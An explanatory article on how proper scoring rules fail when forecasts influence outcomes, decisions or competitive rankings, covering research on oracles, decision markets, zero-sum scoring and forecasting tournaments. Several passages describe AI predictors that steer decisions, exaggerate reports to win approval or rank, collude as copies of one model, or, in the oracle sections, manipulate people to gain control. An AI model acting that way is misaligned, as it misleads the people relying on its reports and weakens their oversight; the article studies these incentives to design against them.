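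The honesty result wouldn't carry over to an agent that also wants permission to act. Lovén explicitly excludes incentives other than the score, and the model contains no decision that depends on the report. As with other smooth proper scores, a small misreport barely lowers the expected score, so if the chance of approval rose steadily with the claimed M, the agent would gain by exaggerating slightly, however large the margin.

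## What happens when a prediction changes the outcome it predicts?

A newspaper's forecast of a bank run can help cause one, because depositors who read it may withdraw their money. Researchers call this performative prediction, a term from a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues. It breaks the fourth condition of the basic theorem, that the report does not affect the outcome. Boutilier's weather forecaster met this condition, because the forecast could move a ceremony indoors but could not affect whether it rained.

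### A forecast of a bank run

Suppose that publishing a forecast q makes the probability of a run 0.1 + 0.8q. A forecast of 0.5 is then the only one that matches the probability after publication. Such a forecast is self-consistent, or a fixed point. It also has the lowest expected Brier score of any forecast:

| Forecast | Probability of a run after publication | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
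| 0 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | −0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.70 | −0.21 |
| 1 | 0.90 | −0.10 |

The expected Brier score includes a penalty for the outcome's uncertainty, which a forecaster normally can't change. In the bank example, a forecast of 1 is off by 0.1, which adds a penalty of 0.01, but it also makes the outcome more predictable, which reduces the uncertainty penalty from 0.25 to 0.09. A forecast of 0 has the same expected score, so the scoring gives the forecaster no reason to care whether the bank survives.

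### How wrong the best-paid forecast can be

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) let the probability of the outcome be any smooth function f of the reported probability. They treat a report as honest if it is self-consistent, meaning that it equals the outcome's probability after the report is made, because readers can then rely on it. If f is drawn at random from a broad class of functions, then with probability 1 no report strictly between 0 and 1 is self-consistent and also gives the forecaster the highest expected score.

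The reason is that a small misreport costs almost nothing. Near a self-consistent report q, changing the report changes the expected score at the rate G′(q)·f′(q), where G is the curve of honest expected scores. This is zero only if the report has no influence there or q is at the bottom of the curve, which for the Brier score is 0.5. At the best report between 0 and 1, the gain from influence balances the cost of misreporting:

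q − f(q) = f′(q)·G′(q)/G″(q)

For the Brier score, the right-hand side is f′(q)·(q − 0.5). Suppose a forecast q makes the probability of the event f(q) = 0.525 + 0.25q. The self-consistent forecast is 0.7, since it makes the probability 0.7. But a forecast of 0.8 gets the best expected score, even though it makes the probability 0.725.

The error is therefore at most half the slope of f. Oesterheld and colleagues divide the slope by √2 instead, because they measure distance across the probabilities of both outcomes. In their simulations, errors reached this limit for slopes up to 0.5. At a slope of 0.5, a forecaster may claim certainty about an event with a probability of only 0.75. With steeper slopes the error shrinks, because the outcome follows the forecast more closely. A forecaster can still have a large influence when its error is small. In the first bank example, the highest-scoring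 forecasts are wrong by only 0.1, but they move the probability of a run by 0.4 from its self-consistent value.

Given the formula, one remedy is to choose a score for which G′/G″ is small. With G(q) = e^(80q), the best forecast in the first bank example is 0.55, and the resulting probability is 0.54. But a small misreport near 0.6 then lowers the expected score about 3,000 times as much as the same misreport near 0.5, so a model trained on this score might learn little about the lower probabilities. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every score with such small errors has this kind of imbalance, and that the imbalance grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

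With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every way a forecast could affect the probabilities, even if the strength of its influence is fixed. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes and the Brier score, the distance between the forecast with the highest expected score and the resulting probabilities averaged 0.10.

There may also be several self-consistent forecasts. In a bank-run example of theirs, the probability after publication is

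f(q) = q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9)

Forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all self-consistent. Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 have the same expected Brier score, −0.09, although 0.1 is far better for the bank. A forecast of 1 makes a run 94.6 percent likely and has the highest expected score, −0.054.

### Paying a salary and auditing the forecast

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, defines honesty differently, as reporting an event's probability before the forecast influences it. In one of Chan's models, a confident election forecast makes the leading candidate's supporters stay at home. If the candidate would otherwise win with probability 0.9, publishing 0.9 reduces the chance to about 0.64. Chan still counts 0.9 as the honest report, although the self-consistent report is about 0.78.

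Chan adds audits that are more likely to catch larger misreports. These audits reduce manipulation under a proper score but don't eliminate it. In the example with a self-consistent forecast of 0.7, an expected fine of 4.5 times the squared misreport lowers the best report from 0.8 to 0.71. No finite multiple of the squared misreport lowers it to 0.7, because the fine, like the expected score lost by misreporting, is almost zero for small misreports.

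Chan proposes paying the forecaster a fixed salary and relying on the audit alone. The forecaster then gains nothing from influencing the outcome and minimises the expected fine by reporting honestly. But the auditor needs a way to find out what the probability would have been without the forecast, and Chan says it is unclear how to fine an algorithm.

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

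A forecast can't influence anyone who never sees it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, use this fact to design an oracle, an AI system that can affect the world only by answering questions. They worry that a capable oracle might use its answers to manipulate people into giving it more control. Their counterfactual oracle works as follows:

1. The oracle gives its answer.
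2. With a small probability, the system hides the answer from everyone. This is called an erasure.
3. After an erasure, an automatic system waits for the outcome and pays the oracle a proper score.
4. If there is no erasure, the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of 0, and only then do people read the answer.

The oracle can earn a reward only if nobody reads its answer, so its best answer is the probability of the event if nobody reads it. If a bank run has a probability of 0.2 when no forecast is published, the oracle reports 0.2, regardless of how publishing the forecast would affect the probability of a run.

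Predictions that people read can therefore be wrong. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. A company might earn 6 if nobody saw the prediction. If people saw it, the company would earn 70 percent of that amount plus 60 percent of the predicted profit, so a published prediction of 6 led to a profit of 7.8. A self-consistent prediction, one that would match the profit after being published, would have been 10.5. The network's error fell to zero for unread predictions but not for published ones.

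*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want to use the predictions to prevent the predicted outcomes. A forecast of what would happen if nobody read the warning serves that purpose, so it may be the right kind to ask for.

The design has other drawbacks. The oracle learns only from erased answers, so if one answer in a hundred is erased, the other 99 contribute nothing to its training. The automatic system must be able to check the outcome and resist manipulation. If the question is whether a medical treatment will work, someone must test the treatment even when nobody has read the forecast. And after an erasure, the operators can't put the same question to a second oracle, because the first might then predict a world influenced by the second one's answer.

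*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the model the system uses for planning, so its operators don't have to hide any real answers.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, chooses from a short list of answers that its operators consider safe. The operators do read the answer, so it can still be self-fulfilling, for instance if it names a stock that investors then buy. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking questions whose best answer stays the same once people know it.

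### Forecasts that decide what to do

Another approach is to ask for a forecast under each possible response. A central bank could ask how likely a bank run is if it guarantees deposits and how likely if it doesn't. Hudson (2024) explains in *Joint Scoring Rules* that this removes the forecast's influence if the forecast affects the outcome only through the choice of response. The list of responses must be detailed enough. If it covers only which restaurant to visit, a professor who sees a forecast of a disappointing meal may order something cheap and make the forecast come true.

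With conditional forecasts, the central bank can score only the forecast for the action it takes, because it never learns what would have happened after the other. A forecaster can therefore gain by steering the choice, even without the kind of private stake in the decision that Boutilier's forecaster had.

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which a company will invest in either solar or wind energy. The company uses a decision market, a mechanism Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. Experts update a public forecast for each action, and the company pays each expert for improving on the previous forecast for the action it chooses.

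The last expert to arrive finds these forecasts:

| Investment | Current forecast of a profit | The expert's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Wind | 2/5 | 2/5 |

If the expert corrects the solar forecast, the company will choose wind, and the expert will earn nothing because the wind forecast was already right. If the expert also claims that wind has no chance of a profit, the company will choose solar. The expert then expects to earn 1/9 under the Brier score for correcting the solar forecast, and the company makes the worse investment. (Chen and colleagues get 2/9 because they add the squared errors for both outcomes.)

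Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that a single expert has a similar incentive. Suppose action A succeeds with probability 0.5 and action B with probability 0.25. If the expert reports honestly, the decision maker chooses A, and the expert's expected Brier score is −0.25. If the expert gives A a probability of only 0.2, the decision maker chooses B, and the expected score rises to −0.19 because B's outcome is more predictable. Othman and Sandholm proved that when the decision maker always takes the action that looks best, no score that treats all outcomes alike can reliably lead to the best action.

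### Occasional random choices

Honesty becomes the best strategy again if every action has some chance of being taken and the company divides the score for the action it takes by the chance of taking that action. Suppose the company has a 99 percent chance of choosing the investment that looks better and a 1 percent chance of choosing the other. It multiplies the expert's payment by 100/99 in the first case and by 100 in the second. On average, the expert earns as much as if the company had made both investments and scored both forecasts.

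The honest expert in the energy example now expects to score 0.11 on the solar forecast and 0 on the wind forecast. Claiming that wind has no chance would lose 0.16 on the wind forecast, for an expected total of −0.05. Chen and colleagues compare the company to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will prepare equally for all the questions if any of them might be marked and those less likely to be marked count for more.

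They prove that a decision market can make honesty strictly optimal in this way only if every action has a positive probability. The company can make the chance of a bad action as small as it likes, but the payments after that action become correspondingly large. Hudson objects that people often can't commit to a bad enough action, and that when the forecaster is a machine-learning model, very small probabilities require very large amounts of training data. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022) uses strictly proper scores for decisions to train agents in a simulated market, where trying a bad action harms nobody.

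### Paying the expert with shares

A decision maker who won't randomise can still get good advice by giving the expert a share in the result. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, consider an expert who recommends an action and predicts its outcome. They prove that if a payment rule always makes it best for the expert to recommend the right action, it can strictly reward accurate predictions only of the outcome's expected value to the decision maker. A rule that also rewarded accuracy about the range of possible profits, for example, would give the expert a reason to recommend an action with predictable profits over a better but riskier one.

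They interpret every payment rule that works as giving or selling the expert shares in the project. Suppose the expert reports an expected value m and the project turns out to be worth y. One such rule pays

m·y − m²/2

The expert in effect buys m shares, each worth y, at a price that rises from 0 for the first to m for the last. The expert does best by buying until the price reaches a share's expected value, so the number bought reveals that value. If the true expected value is v, the expert's average payment is v²/2 − (m − v)²/2. An honest recommendation of wind therefore earns 0.08 on average, and an honest recommendation of solar earns 0.056.

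If a profitable project is worth 1 and an unprofitable one 0, twice this payment equals the RLCR reward. A model trained with RLCR is in the expert's position, with its answer as the recommended action and correctness as the value. Doubling only the Brier term can therefore make a model give up, because the extra term rewards predictability.

Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that when there are several experts, nobody should be able to profit from a failed project by selling shares short. The decision maker must also be able to give the result a numerical value, which Hudson considers difficult in many settings. The payment also fails if the action changes the decision maker's values or their ability to report those values honestly.

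### Competing forecasters

Hudson proposes asking two or more forecasters and rewarding each with its own proper score minus the average score of the others. These rewards always add up to zero. With the Brier score, all the forecasters face the same uncertainty penalty for the action taken, so it cancels out. Each forecaster's expected reward then depends only on how its misreporting compares with the others', so it gains nothing by making the outcome more predictable.

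In Hudson's main version, the decision maker believes the most favourable forecast for each action and takes the action that then looks best. In Othman and Sandholm's example, this gives the following expected scores:

| Report for A, report for B | One forecaster | Against an honest rival |
|---|---|---|
| Honest: 0.5, 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Understates A: 0.2, 0.25 | −0.19 | −0.09 |
| Overstates B: 0.5, 0.6 | −0.31 | −0.12 |

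Understating A no longer works because the rival's honest forecast still leads the decision maker to choose A. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision maker takes the best action and all forecasts for it are honest. He also proves that no symmetric score has this property unless it is zero-sum. Forecasters have no reason to lie about actions other than the best one, but they don't always have a strict reason to be honest. The decision maker can give them a strict reason for some of these actions by occasionally choosing among the ones they consider acceptable, which never risks a disastrous action.

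Zero-sum scoring also helps with the original bank run. Suppose the newspaper publishes the average of two forecasts and pays each forecaster the difference between their Brier scores. In the only equilibrium, both report 0.5.

Hudson's theorems assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. A better-informed forecaster may still gain by steering the decision. Suppose the decision maker averages two forecasts for each action, and the rival correctly gives A a probability of 0.5 but gives B 0.45 when the true probability is 0.25. If the better-informed forecaster reports honestly, the decision maker chooses A and the forecaster earns nothing. If it instead gives A a probability of 0.1, the averages become 0.30 for A and 0.35 for B, so the decision maker chooses B and the forecaster earns 0.04 from the rival's error about B.

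Collusion is another risk. If both forecasters report a probability of 0.2 for A and report B honestly, the decision maker chooses B and both score zero, the same as if they had been honest. Forecasters who both prefer B for some other reason can therefore lie about A without lowering their scores. Each could gain 0.09 by breaking the agreement and reporting A honestly, which may be enough to stop two independent experts from colluding. This incentive is less reassuring if the forecasters are copies of one model, because they may have the same preferences and make the same choice.

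### Does training reward influence?

A trained model's forecasts can influence events even if training never rewarded influence, but some training does reward it. Suppose the probability of a bank run is 0.1 + 0.8q, where q is the published forecast. A developer using reinforcement learning publishes a range of forecasts around 0.6 and reinforces those with the highest scores. Forecasts further from 0.5 score better on average, so the model will move towards 1.

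If the developer instead treats each recorded outcome as fixed and adjusts the forecast to fit it, the model's forecasts will move towards 0.5. A forecast of 0.6 makes the probability 0.58, and a forecast of 0.58 then makes it 0.564. Oesterheld and colleagues show that such repeated training converges on self-consistent forecasts under suitable conditions. Prediction markets also produce nearly self-consistent forecasts if each trader has little influence.

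The second method produces a model that doesn't choose forecasts for their effects, but those forecasts can still do harm. In the example with three self-consistent forecasts, a model that starts below 0.6 ends at 0.1, and one that starts above 0.6 ends at 0.9, where a run is very likely. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) also warns that an oracle with no awareness of its situation could produce a self-fulfilling prophecy.

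Training a language model to predict existing text doesn't reward influence either, because the text is already written. Hudson describes four ways in which a predictor might come to seek influence anyway:

- It learns to search through possible predictions and picks the one with the highest expected score.
- Developers or markets select the models whose predictions score best after people have acted on them.
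- It learns from historical data to aim for a high score, then keeps that aim when its predictions can affect the outcome.
- Developers build it by some process other than gradual adjustment of its weights.

The third resembles the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. A model that aims for accuracy by any means and one that ignores its own influence make the same predictions about events that are already over, so they receive the same training score. In a comment on *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson doubts that training only on such data can give a model incentives that generalise as developers want.

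Hudson tested zero-sum training on small neural networks in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. In the first experiment, training deliberately rewarded the networks for influencing the choice of action. Without zero-sum scoring, the networks became more accurate about the chosen actions but less accurate across all actions, and the decision maker's results stopped improving early. With zero-sum scoring, both accuracy and results kept improving.

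The second experiment started with a network that had already learned to steer. Removing the reward for influence reduced the steering, as did zero-sum training against an identical copy. Zero-sum training with two slightly different predictions from the same network reduced it faster and by a larger amount, possibly because it led the decision maker to try a wider range of actions. These networks were far simpler than language models, and Hudson proposes testing in more complex environments next.

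## What do forecasting competitions reward?

Hudson's competing forecasters each earn the difference between their own score and the others' average score, so a narrow win earns little more than a narrow loss. Most real competitions reward rank instead. The organiser adds up each entrant's proper scores and gives the prize to the highest total, however small the margin. This breaks the fifth condition of the basic theorem, that the respondent wants to maximise their expected score.

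### Exaggerating to win

Suppose a competition has one question and two forecasters, who both believe that the event has a probability of 0.6. One forecaster reports 0.6, and a coin toss settles ties.

| Report | Expected Brier score | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.2500 | 40% |
| 0.60 | −0.2400 | 50% |
| 0.61 | −0.2401 | 60% |
| 1.00 | −0.4000 | 60% |

Any report above 0.6 beats the rival whenever the event happens. Moving from 0.60 to 0.61 worsens the expected score by 0.0001 and raises the chance of winning by ten percentage points. A report of 1 has a much worse expected score than 0.61 but wins just as often.

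If the rival works this out too, each has a reason to report slightly higher than the other until both report 1. Neither can then win more often by changing their report, because a lower one wins only 40 percent of the time. Each wins half the time, as they would have with honest reports, but the organiser learns only that both thought the event more likely than not.

An honest forecaster can do even worse when there are three entrants. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an event with a true probability of 0.5. Alice reports 0.5, Bob 0.9 and Charlie 0.1. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't, so Alice can't win, even though she is the only accurate forecaster. She would win half the time if she reported 0 or 1.

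In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) found that forecasters who care about both their score and beating a rival should typically exaggerate their probabilities towards 0 or 1. This can make people with well-calibrated beliefs look overconfident. A decision maker who knows how much the forecasters exaggerate can correct for it. Lichtendahl and Winkler also proposed strictly proper joint scoring rules, modelled on sharing a business, that give rivals a reason to cooperate.

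### Hedging to protect a lead

*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) proves that a forecaster who is far ahead can gain by reporting less extreme probabilities than she believes, even when there are many questions. This disproves many organisers' assumption that exaggeration stops helping forecasters once a competition has enough questions.

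In a simple version of their example, an expert knows that the favourite in each of 12 matches has a 0.9 chance of winning. Her rivals know nothing and report 0.5 every time. If she reports 0.9, she gets the highest total score as long as fewer than 30 percent of the matches are upsets. If she reports 0.7, she still gets the highest total as long as fewer than 40 percent are upsets. Hedging lowers her expected score by 0.04 per match but raises her chance of winning from 97.4 to 99.6 percent.

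With 32 matches, the honest expert wins 99.92 percent of the time and the hedging expert more than 99.999 percent. Adding questions therefore doesn't remove the incentive to hedge by 0.2, but it makes that incentive very small. An expert who cared even slightly about her actual score might not hedge.

Monroe and colleagues also find that two competing forecasters will both give reports close to their true beliefs if each has a real chance of winning and is uncertain enough about the other's reports. These conditions are more likely to hold in a competition of moderate length, because the weaker forecaster has little chance of winning a very long one.

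### Why the best forecaster often loses

Even if everybody reports honestly, the most accurate forecaster may not get the highest total. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated a tournament with 100 questions whose true probabilities ranged from 0.05 to 0.95. Each contestant missed the true probability by a fixed amount, too high or too low at random on each question.

The more accurate of two contestants usually wins. Someone who misses by 0.10 beats someone who misses by 0.15 about 78 percent of the time, and beats someone who misses by 0.20 about 92 percent of the time. But when Aldous entered 300 contestants, with errors spread evenly from 0 to 0.3, the winner was most often around the 100th most accurate, and the very best never won.

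The best contestants give nearly identical forecasts, so their scores are nearly identical too. The less accurate contestants' forecasts vary more, and there are so many of these contestants that some will, by luck, have erred towards the actual outcome on most questions, which can put them ahead of the best.

The effect is easiest to calculate when every event has a true probability of 0.5. A perfect forecaster then gets a total Brier score of exactly −25 on 100 questions. Someone who reports 0.4 or 0.6 at random averages −26, with a standard deviation of 1, and beats the perfect forecaster about 14 percent of the time. With 20 such contestants, at least one does so about 95 percent of the time.

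When Aldous made even the best contestants less accurate, with errors of at least 0.05, better forecasters became more likely to win, though less so than one might expect. His simulation gave contestants independent errors, but he warns that real contestants read the same evidence and tend to err in the same direction. Shared errors make it less likely that one contestant wins by luck.

Real tournaments identify skilled forecasters when they select a group instead of a single winner. The Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament, called its top 2 percent "superforecasters". Aldous quotes Mellers and colleagues' finding that these people remained highly accurate on hundreds of questions over the next two years.

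### Choosing the winner by lottery

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) proves that if a competition picks its winner without using chance, it cannot always make honesty strictly the best strategy. Once the rivals' reports are set, each possible outcome either makes a forecaster the winner or doesn't. There are finitely many patterns of winning and losing but infinitely many possible reports, so some different reports must win under exactly the same outcomes and do equally well.

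Their solution is a lottery. With n forecasters and a proper score that lies between 0 and 1, such as 1 − (r − y)², each forecaster's chance of winning a one-question competition is

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

These chances always add up to 1. A forecaster can't change the others' scores, so she can raise her chance of winning only by raising her own expected score, and honesty does that best. In the opening example, against a rival who reports 0.6, reporting 0.6 gives her a 50 percent chance of winning and reporting 1 gives her 42 percent. The subtraction comes from Kilgour and Gerchak's *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (2004), where it determines payments. Dividing each score by the sum of all the scores would not work, because the sum depends on the outcome. GRPO's division by the standard deviation distorts a proper score for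 the same reason.

For a competition with many questions, the organiser could pick one question at random and hold the lottery on that. Honesty is then optimal even if the questions are related, but with n forecasters, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, which is 2 percent in a field of 100.

Witkowski and colleagues' second design holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of independent questions grows, the best forecaster's chance of winning approaches 1. Honesty is strictly optimal if learning about one question tells a forecaster nothing about the others, which would not be true of two questions about the same election. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) notes that the problem is smaller if forecasters see each outcome before making the next prediction, since they can take that outcome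 into account.

However, the chance of picking the best forecaster grows slowly with the number of questions. If one perfect forecaster competes against 99 who are certain of the wrong answer every time, she wins each lottery with probability 0.02, and each of the others wins with probability just under 0.01. Over 100 questions she wins two lotteries on average, but about four times in five at least one of the others wins four or more.

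### How many questions are enough?

Frongillo and colleagues show that the lottery design needs far fewer questions than Witkowski and colleagues had proved sufficient. They also propose choosing the winner with multiplicative weights, a method from machine learning. The organiser adds up each forecaster's scores and draws the winner at random, giving a forecaster with total T a chance proportional to e^(ηT). The organiser chooses η, which controls how strongly a higher total improves a forecaster's chances. No forecaster has a reason to misreport by more than 4η.

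The table applies their formulas to a competition that must have a 95 percent chance of choosing a winner whose average Brier score is expected to be within 0.1 of the best.

| Rule for choosing the winner | Is honesty best? | Enough questions, 100 entrants | Enough questions, 1,000 entrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total, if all are honest anyway | No | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Lottery per question, original bound | Yes | 18 million | 2.3 billion |
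| Lottery per question, improved bound | Yes | 440,000 | 5.6 million |
| Multiplicative weights | Within 0.01 | 170,000 | 210,000 |

These numbers are worst-case guarantees, so an ordinary competition may need fewer questions. How they grow with the number of entrants is more informative. With separate lotteries, the number of questions must grow slightly faster than the number of entrants, while with multiplicative weights it grows only with the logarithm of that number, as it does when the highest total wins.

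None of these rules would strongly favour better forecasters in a competition of ordinary size. A gap of 0.1 per question is already the difference between a perfect forecaster and one who typically misses by 0.32, and a gap of 0.01 would require 100 times as many questions as that. Keeping misreports within 0.01 under multiplicative weights requires an η of 0.0025. With that η, a forecaster who finished a 100-question tournament ten points ahead of a rival would be only 2.5 percent more likely to win than the rival.

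Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) say in *WOMAC* that, to their knowledge, no meaningful competition has used either method, and they think one important reason is the reliance on chance. Their own proposal, which has no lottery, scores each forecaster by the squared distance from the average forecast of the most accurate other entrants, typically the top 5 percent. If an event with a true probability of 0.05 happens, a forecaster who reported 0.06 gets a terrible Brier score, but would score well under their proposal if the leading forecasters' average were 0.04.

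The WOMAC scoring method was tested on data from a US government forecasting programme and from a 2023 contest run by the blog Astral Codex Ten, in which 1,683 forecasters answered all 50 questions. In both datasets, forecasters' WOMAC scores on some questions predicted their Brier scores on the rest better than their Brier scores on the first set did.

The evidence about honesty is weaker. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting can be an equilibrium if the organiser scores forecasts against the true probabilities, but they have no such proof for WOMAC. Like reciprocal scoring, WOMAC can penalise a forecaster for knowing something that the best of the other forecasters don't. Srinivasan and colleagues argue that entrants won't just try to guess each other's forecasts, because the outcomes determine whose forecasts count.

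### Metaculus's prize formula

The forecasting platform Metaculus divides prize money without a lottery, using a formula from its *Scores FAQ*. Its peer score is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's log score and those of the other forecasters on the same question. Subtracting the others' scores doesn't change a forecaster's best report, so the peer score is proper for a single question.

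Several details protect this property or reward effort:

- **Time weighting.** Metaculus averages the score over the whole time a question is open. Forecasters can update their reports, and the time before their first report counts as 0, so those who expect a positive score should start early.
- **Early resolution.** If a question resolves early, the remaining time also counts as 0. Otherwise forecasters could exploit a question such as whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030. It can resolve early only as a yes, so they could report nearly 100 percent at first and lower their reports near the deadline.
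- **Hidden forecasts.** Many tournament questions hide the community's median forecast at first, because copying it would earn a decent score.
- **Question weights.** Metaculus usually gives less weight to questions that are closely related to others in the tournament.

Metaculus adds up each forecaster's peer scores and, if the total is positive, awards a share of the prize money in proportion to the total squared. Before March 2024, it used an exponential formula. It expected the change to result in far fewer tournaments where one person took 90 percent of the money.

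Its example has 30 questions and a $1,000 prize pool. One forecaster averages +40 per question, another is just as good but joins halfway, and a third averages +10. Their totals are 1,200, 600 and 300. Two other forecasters have negative totals and win nothing. The pool is divided in proportion to the squares of the positive totals, so the three receive about $762, $190 and $48. Since June 2025 Metaculus has not paid prizes below $50, so the third forecaster would now get nothing.

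Squaring also rewards risk. Consider a forecaster who believes an event has a probability of 0.7 when everyone else reports 0.6. If we ignore the effect on other people's totals, the report that earns the most prize money satisfies

reported odds = honest odds × (total if yes ÷ total if no)

as long as both totals are positive. The best report depends on how many points the forecaster expects from the other questions:

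| Points from other questions | Best report |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.71 |
| 300 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.999 |

The last report is the highest that Metaculus allows. A forecaster with only 100 other points would lose everything if the event didn't happen, but would still increase the expected prize by almost half. Metaculus calls its method "essentially proper" for tournaments with enough independent questions. That description is fair for a forecaster with a large total, but not for one with a small total near the end of a tournament.

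### What forecasters do

The clearest evidence of strategic forecasting comes from Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest on Kaggle, a data science competition platform, to predict American college basketball games. Witkowski and colleagues report that he told Kaggle he had modelled the other entrants' forecasts as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

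The contest had 442 forecasters, and each entry gave a probability for all 2,278 possible pairings of teams. A knockout tournament with 68 teams has only 67 games, so most of the forecasts never received a score. Luck and strategy could therefore play a large part.

It is harder to say how many forecasters exaggerate, because an honest but overconfident forecaster would submit the same reports. Landgraf's method also took work, and an entrant who can't predict what the others will report has little to gain from such a calculation. Monroe and colleagues expect reports to stay nearly honest under this kind of uncertainty. The superforecasters' lasting accuracy suggests that prizes for rank don't necessarily ruin forecasts, though it doesn't show that every report was honest.

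Reputation can push forecasts the other way. *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2004) compares winner-take-all contests with markets in which forecasters want to seem well informed. Forecasts in the contests differ too much from each other. If people in the market assume that forecasters are honest, forecasters shade their reports towards what everyone already believed.

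Exaggeration doesn't always harm the organiser. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 result by Lichtendahl and others that, in one model, the average of strategic forecasts is more accurate than the average of honest ones. Suppose two people start at 0.5 and independent evidence moves each of them to 0.7. Their combined evidence supports a probability of about 0.84, but the average of their honest reports is only 0.7. Exaggeration moves that average towards 0.84. An organiser with honest reports can make the same adjustment to the average, and Witkowski and colleagues note that such methods consistently beat simple averaging in practice.

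### Leaderboards for AI models

Srinivasan and colleagues point out that machine-learning leaderboards have the same structure as forecasting competitions. Leaderboards rank models by their total scores on a set of questions, and a high place brings prestige and money. These rewards can matter even if only the developer wants to win. A developer who rewarded a model only for outscoring its rivals would train it to exaggerate, even if the underlying score were proper.

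Choosing between versions of a model can have a similar effect without dishonest intent. If two versions have the same expected score, the one with more variable scores is more likely to come first in a large field. Entering many versions also increases a developer's chance of winning. In the example where every event has a probability of 0.5, a developer who enters 20 versions, each off by 0.1 in a random direction, would beat a perfect model about 95 percent of the time. The basketball contest limited this advantage by allowing each participant only two entries.

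Small differences in score mean little on a short list of questions. For two models that typically miss the true probability by 0.10 and 0.15, the expected gap in average Brier score is about 0.0125. That gap reaches twice its standard error only after roughly 600 independent questions. Related questions provide less information, so 600 questions about a few elections would not be enough. When the top models on a leaderboard have nearly equal scores, their order may therefore be due to luck.

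A leaderboard that scores only resolved questions includes events that happened early and leaves out those that have not happened yet and may never happen. Until the remaining deadlines pass, this makes models that report high probabilities look better than they are.

Scoring each model against the best of the other models, as WOMAC does, could make scores depend less on luck. But like other peer scores, it would penalise a model for avoiding an error that most of the top models share.

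## How do human respondents and raters behave under proper scoring rules?

A forecaster with no rivals to beat may still misreport. Honest reporting earns the highest average payment, but many people will accept a lower average to reduce their risk. Suppose an experimenter pays 1 minus the squared error. Someone who believes an event has a probability of 0.8 and reports 0.8 earns 0.96 if it happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. If this person values money by its square root, so that each extra dollar matters less than the one before, the best report is about 0.74. This report raises the lower payment from 0.36 to 0.45 and reduces the higher one from 0.96 to 0.93. The average payment falls only from 0.840 to 0.836.

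The same person would report 0.58 for a belief of 0.6, 0.83 for a belief of 0.9 and 0.96 for a belief of 0.99. Risk aversion therefore moves reports towards 0.5, whereas prizes based on rank usually move them away from it.

### Correcting for risk aversion

One remedy is to measure each person's distortion and correct for it. In *A Truth Serum for Non-Bayesians*, Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues (2009) ask people to report probabilities for events with known probabilities as well as for the events of interest. If someone reports 0.74 for an event with a known probability of 0.8, the researchers treat that person's other reports of 0.74 as 0.8. They don't need to know why the person's reports are distorted, so the method also works for people who don't follow the standard theory of choice under risk.

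The method is laborious because each respondent needs their own correction table, built from many questions. Some people also answer 0.5 for a range of probabilities, and the table can't convert that answer back to the person's actual probability. Kothiyal, Spinu and Wakker showed in 2011 that adding a fixed amount to the payment for one of the two outcomes removes this bunching at 0.5. The rule stays proper because the added amount doesn't depend on the report.

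Another remedy is to let the score determine the respondent's chance of winning a fixed prize instead of the size of a payment. Under the binarized scoring rule, which Hossain and Okui (2013) introduced in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, a computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 after the report. The respondent wins the prize if the squared error is below that number, so the chance of winning is 1 minus the squared error. Here are the chances for someone who believes the event has a probability of 0.8.

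| Report | Chance of winning if the event happens | If it doesn't | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 0.8 | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 0.7 | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Because the only possible payments are the prize or nothing, anyone who prefers the prize wants the highest overall chance of winning it, whatever their attitude to risk. Sandroni and Shmaya apply the same principle to Prelec's truth serum, which needs no answer key.

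In Hossain and Okui's experiments, reports came closer to the true probabilities under the binarized rule than under a quadratic rule paid in money. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, found the same when each participant saw only one of the two methods. These comparisons show only that the binarized rule did better, and people may still misreport under it.

### What people do when they see the numbers

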